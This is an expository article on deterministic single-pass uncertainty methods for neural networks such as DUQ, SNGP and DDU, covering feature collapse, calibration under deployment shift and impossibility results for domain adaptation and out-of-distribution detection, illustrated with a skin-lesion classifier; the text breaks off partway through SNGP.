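# Can deterministic uncertainty methods guarantee that their uncertainty estimates are reliable?

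## What deterministic uncertainty methods are

Deterministic uncertainty methods are machine learning techniques that estimate uncertainty with one neural network with fixed weights, in one forward pass (a single run of the input through the network). They are an alternative to older techniques that run several networks, or one network several times, and compare the answers. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) gave the class its name, though its best-known members date from 2020 and 2021.

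### Why class probabilities are not enough

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax layer, which turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one. These numbers often work as probabilities for inputs close to the training data, but they can be unreliable for other inputs. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs and then given a picture of a bird. It has to divide all its probability between cat and dog, and its training doesn't determine how. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, compared networks trained on the same data and found that, on the same unfamiliar input, some spread their probability evenly while others put nearly all of it on one class. With a usable measure of uncertainty, a system could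 withhold such predictions or pass them to a human expert.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to label photographs of skin lesions as melanoma or benign, and a second hospital uses it. The classifier's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, so more data would not remove it. For example, some early melanomas and some moles look alike in a photograph. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, which more data would reduce. If the first hospital had no photographs of lesions under a fingernail, adding a few hundred would help. Mukhoti and colleagues turn this into a test at a single input: epistemic uncertainty should be high if the model has not seen the input in training, and should fall once the input is added to the training set.

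In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the line between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the features it receives. If the classifier also had a biopsy result, much of the "irreducible" uncertainty in classifying a photograph would go away.

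### What several passes buy, and what they cost

The older techniques measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, which engineers train separately from different random starting weights. Suppose two members give a lesion melanoma probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, exactly as if both had answered 0.5, but the two situations differ. Entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads, makes the difference visible:

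entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The entropy of the average prediction is 1 bit in both situations. When the members predict 0.9 and 0.1, each prediction has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits, which measure their disagreement, are treated as epistemic uncertainty. When both predict 0.5, each prediction already has an entropy of 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is treated as aleatoric.

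Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from one network by running the same input through it repeatedly, each time with a new random selection of hidden units switched off.

Both techniques need extra computation at every input to make the comparison. An ensemble of five needs about five times the computation and memory of a single model, both in training and in use. Postels and colleagues measured 5.17 milliseconds per image for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes, against 0.36 for the plain classifier on the same hardware. Two deterministic methods, DUQ and SNGP, took 0.35 and 0.44 milliseconds. They save time only in use, since training them took between two and just over three times as long as training the plain classifier. The longer training may still be worthwhile for a model that runs in a car or on a phone.

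The members of an ensemble also don't always disagree where they should. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* that if every member is confidently wrong in the same region, the ensemble will be too.

### Encoder and uncertainty head

Deterministic uncertainty methods estimate uncertainty from where an input lies in a network's internal representation space. They use a single network with fixed weights, which gives the same output for the same input every time, so they can't measure uncertainty by comparing repeated predictions. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) describes their common design as two functions applied in turn. An encoder *f* maps the input *x* to a representation *z* = *f*(*x*), a list of numbers that condenses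 the input. In one version of the method DUE, the list has 640 entries. An uncertainty head *g* then maps the representation to a predicted label and an uncertainty score, *g*(*z*) = (*ŷ*, *u*).

Heads differ in what they compute from *z*. DUQ measures the distance from *z* to the nearest class centre. SNGP and DUE use a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data it was fitted to. DDU estimates how dense the training examples are around *z*. Evidential heads output a distribution over possible class probabilities.

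The score *u* need not be a probability; it is a distance in DUQ and a log-density in DDU. It also need not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. DDU takes the epistemic part from the density and the aleatoric part from an ordinary softmax, but *probly* (2026) describes DUQ as giving only a total.

### Feature collapse

The head's only input is *z*, so if the encoder maps two inputs to the same representation, they get the same prediction and the same uncertainty score, however well designed the head is. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) gave the name "feature collapse" to the failure in which a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same representation.

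A toy problem in their paper shows how this happens. Each input has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, both of which stay within a few units of zero in the training data. The label depends only on the sign of *x*₁, apart from a little noise. An encoder that keeps *x*₁ and discards *x*₂ therefore loses no accuracy, and training does not discourage this. The input (1, 1000) is very far from anything in the training data, but the encoder maps it to 1, just as it does the ordinary input (1, 0). A head that measures distance between encoded inputs will therefore find zero distance between the two.

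Van Amersfoort and colleagues say that whether this is a fault depends on what *x*₂ represents. The network should flag a value of 1000 if *x*₂ is a medical measurement, but should ignore *x*₂ if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training labels cannot show which case applies, because the best classifier is the same in both. Any remedy for feature collapse therefore requires a judgement about which differences between inputs matter, and that judgement has to come from outside the training labels.

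van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, show the same thing happening in a trained network. They took two clusters of points in a plane as the classes and added a grid of unrelated points. An unconstrained encoder squeezed the plane into a single line, and a marked point from an empty part of the plane ended up on top of one of the classes.

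### Two families of remedy

One family of remedies preserves distances. It asks the encoder to be a bi-Lipschitz map, which neither stretches nor shrinks any distance by more than fixed factors. For some constants *a* and *b* greater than zero, and for every pair of inputs,

*a* · *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ≤ *b* · *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *d* stands for a distance between inputs or between representations. The lower bound rules out collapse. In the toy problem (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1000 apart, so with *a* = 0.1 their representations must be at least 100 apart. The upper bound keeps small changes in the input from causing large jumps, which helps the network to generalise, but alone it is no protection, because an encoder that maps everything to one point satisfies it too.

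Some methods pursue these bounds with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss that discourages the output from reacting too strongly or too weakly to the input. Others use spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch its input. Spectral normalization needs residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that changes in the input carry through. Both approaches require a choice of distance, which in practice is the straight-line distance between pixel values. Postels and colleagues doubt that this distance means much for images. Shifting a photo of a lesion slightly can change more pixels than a small change of colour that matters for diagnosis.

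The other family preserves information about the input in the representation but does not constrain distances. Training can include a second network that reconstructs the input from the representation, or it can teach the encoder to tell individual images apart (contrastive learning). Invertible networks go further by using layers that cannot lose information before the final classification.

However, an encoder can preserve all the information in its input and still place distant inputs close together. For example, an encoder that divides *x*₂ by a million loses nothing, since one can multiply it back, but it places (1, 1000) only 0.001 away from (1, 0). In experiments by Charpentier and colleagues, reconstruction did not prevent collapse, while bi-Lipschitz constraints reduced it, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints also lowered accuracy on shifted data, perhaps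 because the encoder had to keep features that are irrelevant to the label, such as the colour of a digit.

### The taxonomy

Postels and colleagues sort the methods by remedy and by uncertainty head. In the table, "Gaussian mixture" means one bell-shaped density per class, and "normalizing flow" means a more flexible, learned density model.

| Method | What the encoder should preserve | Means | Uncertainty head |
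|---|---|---|---|
| DCS (distance-based confidence score) | Distances | Contrastive loss | Class centres |
| DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) | Distances | Gradient penalty | Class centres |
| SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) | Distances | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process |
| DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) | Distances | Spectral normalization | Gaussian process |
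| DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) | Distances | Spectral normalization | Gaussian mixture |
| DCU | Information | Contrastive learning | Gaussian mixture |
| MIR | Information | Reconstruction of the input | Gaussian mixture |
| PostNet (posterior network) | Information | Entropy term in the loss | Normalizing flow |
| Invertible networks | Information | Layers that lose nothing | Normalizing flow |

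Researchers disagree about which methods belong to this class. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg reserve the name for DUQ, DDU, DUE and a few related methods, and put SNGP among methods that treat only the last layer probabilistically. They put evidential networks, including PostNet, in a separate family, whereas Charpentier and colleagues include evidential heads in the class. All these methods estimate uncertainty in a single pass through one network with fixed weights, so the broader definition is more natural here.

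The survey describes these methods as attractive when response time is critical and as aimed mainly at recognising unfamiliar inputs. It also notes the limitation that a single network represents only one of the many networks that can fit the same training data. Gillis and Trappenberg rate DUQ, DDU and DUE as high on recognising unfamiliar inputs and medium to high on calibration, but the evidence they cite for both ratings is the paper that introduced DDU, so the ratings are hardly independent. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) is less favourable, saying that inference takes little compute but the uncertainty depends on the geometry of the learned features and on the assumptions of the estimator that reads them.

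### What a good uncertainty score does

Researchers judge uncertainty scores in several ways, and a score can pass one test while failing another.

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. For example, of the lesions it labels with confidence 0.8, it labels 80% correctly. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Liu and colleagues warn that a predictor can score perfectly on this measure while ignoring its input. If 5% of the lesions are melanomas, a program that labels every photograph benign with confidence 0.95 is calibrated but useless for detecting melanomas.

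Error ranking is how well a score places wrong predictions above right ones, whatever its absolute values. The lesions that the classifier mislabels should have higher uncertainty than those it gets right. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The constant program above gets 0.5. Halving every confidence leaves the ranking unchanged but ruins calibration. Postels and colleagues call error ranking "calibration" because most of the methods they tested output no probability to check against frequencies. Their findings on "poor calibration" are therefore about error ranking.

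Out-of-distribution detection means telling inputs unlike the training data from inputs like them, for example a photograph of a tattoo from a photograph of a lesion. A detector can do this without reference to the classifier, so its success does not show that the classifier's errors can be detected. Uncertainty about the label also does not reliably show whether an input is unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense shrinks as training data accumulate, because fewer models remain plausible. It can therefore shrink for a photograph of a tattoo, even though the photograph still does not show a lesion. The argument does not apply directly to distance scores, which can stay high however much data there is. But distance scores measure how unfamiliar a photograph is, and an unfamiliar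 photograph may be easy to label.

### Kinds of deployment shift

These tests become harder when the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. Any such difference is a deployment shift, and the move to the second hospital could cause several kinds.

- In a covariate shift the inputs change, but the chance of each label given an input does not. The second hospital sees more older patients, while a given photograph is as likely to show a melanoma as before.
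- In a label shift the proportions of the labels change, but each class looks the same as before. The second hospital is a referral centre, and 20% of its lesions are melanomas instead of 5%.
- In a change of the input-label relation, the same input gets its labels with different probabilities. The second hospital's pathologists apply a stricter criterion to borderline lesions, so photographs that used to count as melanoma now often count as benign.

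Real moves tend to mix these, and the hospital may not know which it faces. In the pathologists' case, the photographs can look exactly as they did before.

### The question

Several of these methods are supported by mathematical arguments as well as test results. Liu and colleagues, for instance, argue that the best possible worst-case uncertainty estimate requires distance awareness, meaning that reported uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data. But meeting a necessary condition doesn't guarantee that the estimates are reliable. The second hospital would want a guarantee that when the classifier reports low uncertainty about a photograph, its label can be trusted, even though the patients, the proportions of disease or the diagnostic criteria have changed. The question is whether any theorem gives such a guarantee for a network that reports its uncertainty in a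 single pass, which sense of "trust" and which kinds of shift the theorem covers, and whether anyone could check its assumptions before relying on it.

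## What a guarantee of reliable uncertainty would have to state

Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, write that for deterministic methods "there is no known way to guarantee" reliable uncertainty estimates. They discuss networks trained to be uncertain on a second dataset, which are not quite the methods described above. But their reason, that no training procedure can cover every way in which an input might be unfamiliar, applies more widely. Whether they are right depends on what counts as a guarantee. Some guarantees are easy to prove but useless, and others are impossible for any method, even one that runs many networks.

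### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose someone guarantees that, of the lesions the classifier labels with confidence 0.9 or more, it labels at least 91% correctly at the second hospital. Before relying on this, the hospital would need to know several things:

- Which quantity the guarantee concerns. Here it is accuracy at a stated confidence, which is a matter of calibration. It could also be coverage (the probability that a predicted set contains the true label), error ranking, or low confidence on unfamiliar inputs.
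- Whether it holds on average, for each group of patients, or for each photograph. An average of 91% can hide a group with 60%.
- Which shifts it covers.
- Whether anyone can check its assumptions, and with what data. Unlabelled photographs from the second hospital are cheap, but biopsy results are not.
- How much data it needs. Some theorems give a bound for a stated number of examples, while others describe only the limit of infinitely many.
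- Whether it is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to use.

The simplest case has no shift. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. If 950 of 1,000 confident test predictions are correct, it gives a lower bound of 91% on the true accuracy, and bounds computed this way are wrong for at most 5% of test sets. If 19 of 20 are correct, the observed accuracy is the same but the bound drops to 68%. For a group with 50 test photographs, the bound is 17 percentage points below the observed accuracy, so guarantees for small groups need much more data in total. A single photograph has no average to bound, and without assumptions about how labels vary between similar inputs, no method can guarantee useful coverage for each input.

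### Trivial forecasters

A forecaster can meet a calibration guarantee without using any information about the patient. The program that calls every lesion benign with 0.95 confidence is calibrated at the first hospital, where 95% of lesions are benign. It is overconfident at the referral centre, where only 80% are.

Coverage is even easier to achieve. A program that answers "benign or melanoma" for every photograph has full coverage under every shift. One that gives this answer to a random nine patients in ten, and an empty set to the rest, has a coverage of exactly 90%. A program that always reports a melanoma probability of 0.5 has low confidence on every input, including all unfamiliar ones. Only error ranking cannot be achieved this way, because a constant score ranks errors no better than guessing.

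A useful guarantee therefore has to include a measure of how informative the predictions are, such as the average size of the prediction sets or the share of inputs on which the model abstains. Another option is a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A program that gives every lesion a melanoma probability of 0.05 scores 0.0475. A classifier that gives a tenth of the lesions 0.41 and the others 0.01 scores 0.033, if those probabilities match the actual frequencies. Both are calibrated, but the classifier gets the lower, better score because it separates high-risk lesions from low-risk ones. Liu and colleagues prefer such scores to calibration error for this reason, and note that the Brier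 score is an upper bound on calibration error.

### Calibration and a change of mix

Even a classifier that tells patients apart can lose its calibration when the mix of inputs changes. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.7 to every label. At the first hospital, half of the photographs are sharp, and it labels 90% of them correctly. The other half are blurred, and it labels 50% of them correctly. Its overall accuracy there is 70%, so it is perfectly calibrated.

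The camera at the second hospital produces only blurred photographs. This is a covariate shift, because a given blurred photograph is as likely to show a melanoma as before. The classifier is now right half the time, but its confidence is still 0.7. In general, if a share *p* of the photographs is sharp, the classifier's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4*p*, which equals 0.7 only when *p* is one half.

A calibration test at the first hospital would not detect this, because the measured error there is zero. No theorem can bound the calibration error at the second hospital by a multiple of the error at the first, because any multiple of zero is zero. Calibration within each group would help. If the classifier assigned 0.9 to sharp photographs and 0.5 to blurred ones, it would stay calibrated however their proportions changed, but not necessarily if the photographs within a group changed.

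*Beyond calibration* (2022) calls it a common confusion to think that a calibrated classifier outputs true probabilities. In its example, a classifier is calibrated and has the best possible accuracy, yet its scores differ from the true probabilities everywhere. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) applies this point to language models. Among answers with the same stated confidence, some are more likely to be right than others, and the errors cancel out on average. The "grouping loss" measures this variation. In the example where the confidence is off by 0.2 in each group, the loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The paper's method estimates a lower bound on the loss by comparing error rates in subgroups, so it can detect the variation but can't rule it out.

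### What carries over under covariate shift

A stronger property does transfer. Let *q*(*x*) be the true probability that photograph *x* shows a melanoma and *s*(*x*) the probability that the classifier states. Let *w*(*x*) be how many times as common *x* is in use as in training, and suppose that *w*(*x*) is never more than *B*. In a covariate shift *q* stays the same, so

average of (*s* − *q*)² in use = average of *w* · (*s* − *q*)² in training ≤ *B* × average of (*s* − *q*)² in training

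For example, if a kind of lesion makes up 0.1% of the training photographs and 2% of those in use, *B* is at least 20. With a mean squared error of 0.001 in training and *B* = 20, the mean squared error in use is at most 0.02. The typical error, its square root, grows from 0.03 to at most 0.14. Calibration error can't exceed the typical error, so it is also at most 0.14. The mean squared error can reach 0.02 if the classifier is exact on 95% of the training photographs and has a squared error of 0.02 on the other 5%, and the second hospital has only photographs like those 5%.

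This is a real guarantee, but each of its assumptions is hard to check.

Nobody observes *q*, because test data contain labels rather than probabilities. The classifier that is always 70% confident is off by 0.2 on every photograph in the example with sharp and blurred photographs. If every label really had a 70% chance of being right, its confidence would be exact, but its Brier score would be 0.21 in both cases. This is because the Brier score is the mean squared error from *q* plus the randomness of the labels. The score is therefore a measurable upper bound on that error, but the bound is tight only if the labels are almost certain given the input. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses this approach to bound the calibration error in use by a reweighted squared error on labelled training data.

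The bound *B* may be unknown or infinite. If the first hospital had no photographs of lesions under a fingernail and the second has some, *B* is infinite and the guarantee is vacuous. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) tries to avoid this by computing the weights from features that are distributed similarly in both datasets. This reduces the difference between the distributions but can't remove it, and the paper doesn't claim to guarantee perfect calibration. As in feature collapse, the features may also lose information that matters. If they leave out whether a lesion is under a nail, the two hospitals' data look alike, but the chance of melanoma given those features may differ between them.

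Stronger results exist when the weights are known. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) proves approximate calibration under covariate shift with known weights, and calibration in the limit of infinite data when the weights can be estimated well enough. It calls the problem "hopeless" if the weights are unknown and can behave arbitrarily. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses the same reweighting identity to control prediction errors under shift, but it does not cover unbounded weights and says that estimated weights require further analysis.

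Finally, the shift may not be a covariate shift. If a label shift raises the proportion of melanomas from 5% to 20%, a photograph with a melanoma probability of 0.5 at the first hospital has a probability of 0.83 at the second. This changes *q*, so the *B*-fold bound does not apply. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives a different guarantee for this case. It corrects the probabilities for the new proportions and bounds the remaining calibration error by the error before the shift plus the error in the estimated weights. The hospital has to know which kind of shift it faces to choose between the two guarantees.

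### Two worlds that look the same

When *B* is infinite, the trouble goes deeper than a weak bound. A short argument shows that no method can do well without a further assumption. It has three premises:

1. The method learns from labelled photographs from the first hospital, and perhaps from unlabelled photographs from the second, but sees no labels from the second.
2. Some lesions at the second hospital, those under fingernails, never occur in the training data.
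3. Nothing that anyone has assumed rules out that all these lesions are melanomas, or that all are benign.

Consider a world in which they are all melanomas and a world in which they are all benign, with no other difference. Both worlds produce the same data, so the method produces the same network in both, and the network reports the same melanoma probability *s* for a given nail lesion. The true probability is 1 in the melanoma world and 0 in the benign world. The errors are 1 − *s* and *s*, which add up to 1, so the network is off by at least one half in one of the worlds. Reporting 0.5 only makes the two errors equal. (If training involves chance, the same holds for the average error.)

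Prediction sets and error rankings have the same problem. A prediction set that contains the true label in both worlds has to contain both labels, which makes it useless. For error ranking, suppose the network labels two nail lesions benign, but exactly one is a melanoma. Whichever lesion gets the higher uncertainty score, there is a world in which the other is the melanoma.

The argument applies to any procedure that turns data into predictions, including ensembles and Bayesian networks as well as deterministic methods. It still allows for low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A network that reports 0.5 for all nail lesions meets the requirement in both worlds, and Liu and colleagues defend such reports as the best protection against the worst case. But the network would have to detect that nail lesions are unfamiliar.

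Versions of the argument appear in several fields. *Learning to Test* (2026), a paper on detecting when a system becomes unstable, considers two systems, one stable and one unstable, that behave identically wherever there is training data. If enough deployment cases lie elsewhere, any test that raises a false alarm in at most 5% of cases for the stable system detects the unstable one in at most 5% of cases. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves a similar theorem for detectors that adjust themselves in use without labels. In its proof, the scores of unfamiliar inputs have exactly the same distribution as the most extreme scores of familiar ones. The paper concludes that every such method needs some assumption to tell the two apart, and traces the proof technique to Huber's 1965 work on robust statistics.

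### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Domain adaptation means learning from labelled data from one distribution (the source) in order to predict labels in another (the target). Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used the two-worlds argument to find out which assumptions make this possible. In their setting the learner gets labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. It has to find a classifier nearly as accurate on the target as the best one in a given class *H*. They considered three assumptions:

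- Covariate shift from source to target.
- Similar inputs: wherever two classifiers in *H* disagree, the inputs are about equally common in source and target.
- A good joint classifier: some classifier in *H* has a low total error on source and target.

Assuming covariate shift and only one of the other two conditions, similarity or low joint error, is not enough. However strict that second condition is, there are a source distribution and a set of target inputs on which every learner can fail. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling of the target meets both assumptions but, with probability at least one half, gives the learner an error of at least one half.

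Both theorems have conditions on *H*. To show that similar inputs are necessary, Ben-David and colleagues require that, on some part of the input space, classifiers in *H* label more than two different sets positive and that these sets are nested. Classifiers with a single threshold satisfy this. To show that a good joint classifier is necessary, they require that the VC dimension of *H* be much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, any finite VC dimension meets this requirement.

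The proofs are based on a simple construction with evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points. Because source and target points alternate, threshold classifiers can hardly tell the two distributions apart. The covariate shift assumption also holds, because no point occurs in both. But the even-numbered points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the data don't indicate which.

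The source and target in this example share no points, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that one can give the missing points a tiny probability in the source without changing the outcome. This agrees with the *B*-fold bound, because *B* becomes finite but so large that the bound is useless.

They also show that reweighting the training data to resemble the target can increase the error on the target. In one task, reweighting reduces this error from 1 to nearly 0. In another, with the same inputs and source labels but opposite target labels, it raises the error from 0 to nearly 1. The learner gets the same data in both tasks, so it can't determine from that data whether to reweight.

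Similar inputs and a good joint classifier are together enough to keep the target error close to the source error. The target error of any classifier in *H* exceeds its source error by at most the distance between the input distributions plus the lowest joint error. If these are 0.03 and 0.02, a classifier with 5% error on the source has at most 10% error on the target. The hospital could estimate the distance from unlabelled photographs, but estimating the joint error requires target labels, which it doesn't have. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, so it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong.

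More data may not help much. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that the required number of examples grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the source and target distributions relate. They also found settings where most of these can be unlabelled examples from the target, which cost less to collect.

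### Impossibility results for out-of-distribution detection

A network that can't know the labels of unfamiliar inputs might still recognise that they are unfamiliar and abstain. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when a method can learn to do this from familiar data alone. They call detection learnable for a collection of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions if one algorithm works for every pair. As the training data grow, the algorithm's expected loss must approach the best possible loss at a rate that holds for the whole collection, whatever share of the inputs at test time is unfamiliar.

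If the collection contains all pairs of distributions, detection is not learnable for any class of classifiers that offers a real choice between accepting and rejecting inputs. The difficulty arises when the two distributions in a pair overlap. Suppose a certain blurry image is equally common among photographs of lesions and photographs of tattoos. It is best to accept the image if 10% of the inputs in use are tattoos, and to reject it if 90% are. The training data contain no tattoos, so this percentage can't be learned from them.

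Even when overlap is forbidden, detection remains unlearnable if each input is rejected by at least one available classifier, the VC dimension of the accept-or-reject decisions is finite, and there is no limit on how many inputs a classifier can accept. Standard neural networks generally meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable for some architecture if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

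Digital images technically meet this condition, since each pixel has finitely many values. But there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28-pixel grey images with 256 shades. With one known class, the network must also be able to represent almost every possible division of these images into familiar and unfamiliar, so the guarantee gives a hospital no useful assurance.

Even without a good threshold, a detector might still rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to ranking and finds similar limits. No algorithm learns to rank well for all pairs of distributions. This holds even when the distributions don't overlap, if the ranking functions have a finite VC dimension and there are enough possible inputs.

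The two papers conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere, though detection can work in some settings. When the number of familiar distributions is finite and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one classifier can come close to the best result on the familiar data and on all the permitted unfamiliar data at once. The papers also distinguish "far" detection, such as telling photographs of objects from handwritten digits, which is learnable under suitable conditions because the two are clearly separate. In "near" detection, such as telling one set of everyday objects from a similar set, the data may overlap, and detection may then not be learnable.

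### Real shifts are not arbitrary

An obvious objection to all these theorems is that they cover cases nobody expects to meet. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detectors work reasonably well in practice although the theory is very pessimistic, and suggest that real data may have properties that make detection easier. They also relax the definition of learning. "Uniform" learning requires a number of examples, fixed in advance, that is enough for every distribution in the collection. "Non-uniform" learning requires only that the algorithm eventually stops and meets its target with the required probability, with no limit on how many examples it may need first.

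| Assumption about familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap wider than a known distance *τ* separates them | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a bounded size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly | Possible | Possible if the familiar region has a bounded size |
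| They do not overlap, and the familiar region is convex (has no dents or holes) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| As in the row above, and the familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible, even if the region has a bounded size |

So the relaxed definition changes several answers, but the absence of overlap is still not enough, contrary to a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

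The case of a gap is closest to deterministic methods, because the detector that Garov and Chaudhuri construct then reduces to a distance-based uncertainty score with a threshold. It accepts an input that lies within *τ* of some training example and rejects any other. Assuming the gap exists, this rule provably never accepts an unfamiliar input and wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training data grow.

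The number of examples needed can still be enormous. One way to guarantee enough of them is to divide the familiar region into cells of diameter *τ* and collect examples in nearly all the cells that matter. A square with sides ten times as long as *τ* takes 225 cells, but the ten-dimensional equivalent takes about 10¹⁵. Real images may vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, which would reduce the number of cells. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the gap may exist in the representation space of a well-trained network, which also has fewer dimensions. But feature collapse removes this gap, and we can't use the training data to check whether the gap exists, because they contain no unfamiliar inputs.

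Liu and colleagues similarly concede that their worst-case analysis treats the labels of unfamiliar inputs as if an adversary chose them. An unfamiliar pickup truck is still much like a familiar truck, so a network that leans towards "truck" is more useful than one that spreads its probability evenly. The reply rejects the third premise of the two-worlds argument. That is reasonable, but the guarantee is then only as good as the reason for ruling out one of the worlds. Good results on past shifts support such a reason but do not prove that the next shift will be similar. Rudner and Toner add that it is often impossible to detect when the assumptions behind a guarantee fail.

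Ben-David and colleagues propose three requirements for a usable assumption. An expert in the field should have some sense of whether it holds, it should have a precise mathematical form, and it should imply a performance guarantee. In 2010, they had the impression that very few of the assumptions in use met all three. A dermatologist could perhaps judge whether melanomas look the same under a nail as elsewhere, but could hardly tell whether some classifier in *H* has a low joint error.

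The hospital can also drop the first premise by obtaining some labels. A single biopsy would distinguish a world in which all nail lesions are melanomas from one in which none are. In less extreme cases, the hospital could biopsy 100 randomly chosen nail lesions and measure the classifier's accuracy on them. By Hoeffding's inequality, its true accuracy on such lesions would be at most 12 percentage points below the observed accuracy, with about 95% confidence.

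## Uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data

A hospital with no biopsy results for nail lesions can't expect a classifier to label them correctly, but it can ask for low confidence on them. DUQ, SNGP and DUE try to do this by raising the reported uncertainty as an input gets further from the training data. An ordinary last layer multiplies the representation by learned weights to get a score for each class, and these scores depend on the representation's distance from the decision boundary rather than from the training data. If the score for melanoma is *z* and the score for benign is 0, the softmax turns *z* = 2 into a melanoma probability of 0.88 and *z* = 20 into almost exactly 1, even if no training example had a *z* above 3.

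### Distance to class centres

DUQ replaces this layer with one centre per class in the representation space. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel gives each class a score, which equals 1 at the class's centre and falls towards 0 with distance. In the simplest version, exp(−*d*²/2), a lesion at distance 0.5 from the benign centre scores 0.88 for benign, and one at distance 3 scores 0.01. A lesion far from every centre scores low for every class, which means high uncertainty.

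To prevent feature collapse, DUQ uses a gradient penalty, which pushes the size of the gradient (how fast the output changes with the input) towards a fixed value. This is weaker than a bi-Lipschitz bound, because the gradient can have the right size if the output changes along one input direction and stays constant along all the others. In the toy problem with inputs (*x*₁, *x*₂), the encoder that keeps *x*₁ and discards *x*₂ has a gradient of size 1 everywhere, so a penalty for departing from 1 would be zero even though the collapse is total. The penalty also applies only at the inputs used in training, so it doesn't control the gradient elsewhere.

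Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) raised a different objection in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, which introduced SNGP. A residual block outputs *x* + *g*(*x*), its input plus a learned change. Forcing the gradient to have size 1 can push *g* towards zero, so that the block just copies its input. In their longer 2022 paper, Liu and colleagues add that the gradient penalty can make training unstable and that layers with class centres are hard to train when there are many classes.

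### A Gaussian process as the last layer

SNGP's last layer is a Gaussian process, which starts with the same uncertainty everywhere and becomes more certain near the data it has seen. How near counts as near depends on a kernel, which in SNGP is

*k*(*z*, *z*′) = exp(−‖*z* − *z*′‖²/2)

where ‖*z* − *z*′‖ is the straight-line distance between two representations. The kernel is 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.0003 at distance 4.

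An exact Gaussian process has to invert a table of the kernel values for all pairs of training examples. The work grows with the cube of their number, so twice as many photographs take eight times as long. The exact formulas also assume numerical outcomes with bell-shaped noise, whereas a classifier has labels. SNGP therefore uses approximations. For two classes, it works like this:

1. The encoder maps the input *x* to its representation *z*.
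2. SNGP converts *z* into *D* random Fourier features, φⱼ = √(2/*D*) · cos(*w*ⱼ · *z* + *b*ⱼ). It draws the weights *w*ⱼ from a standard bell curve and the shifts *b*ⱼ evenly between 0 and 2π, once, before training, and then leaves them alone. In the experiments *D* is 1,024.
3. A linear layer adds up the features with learned weights β to give the score *m* = φ · β.
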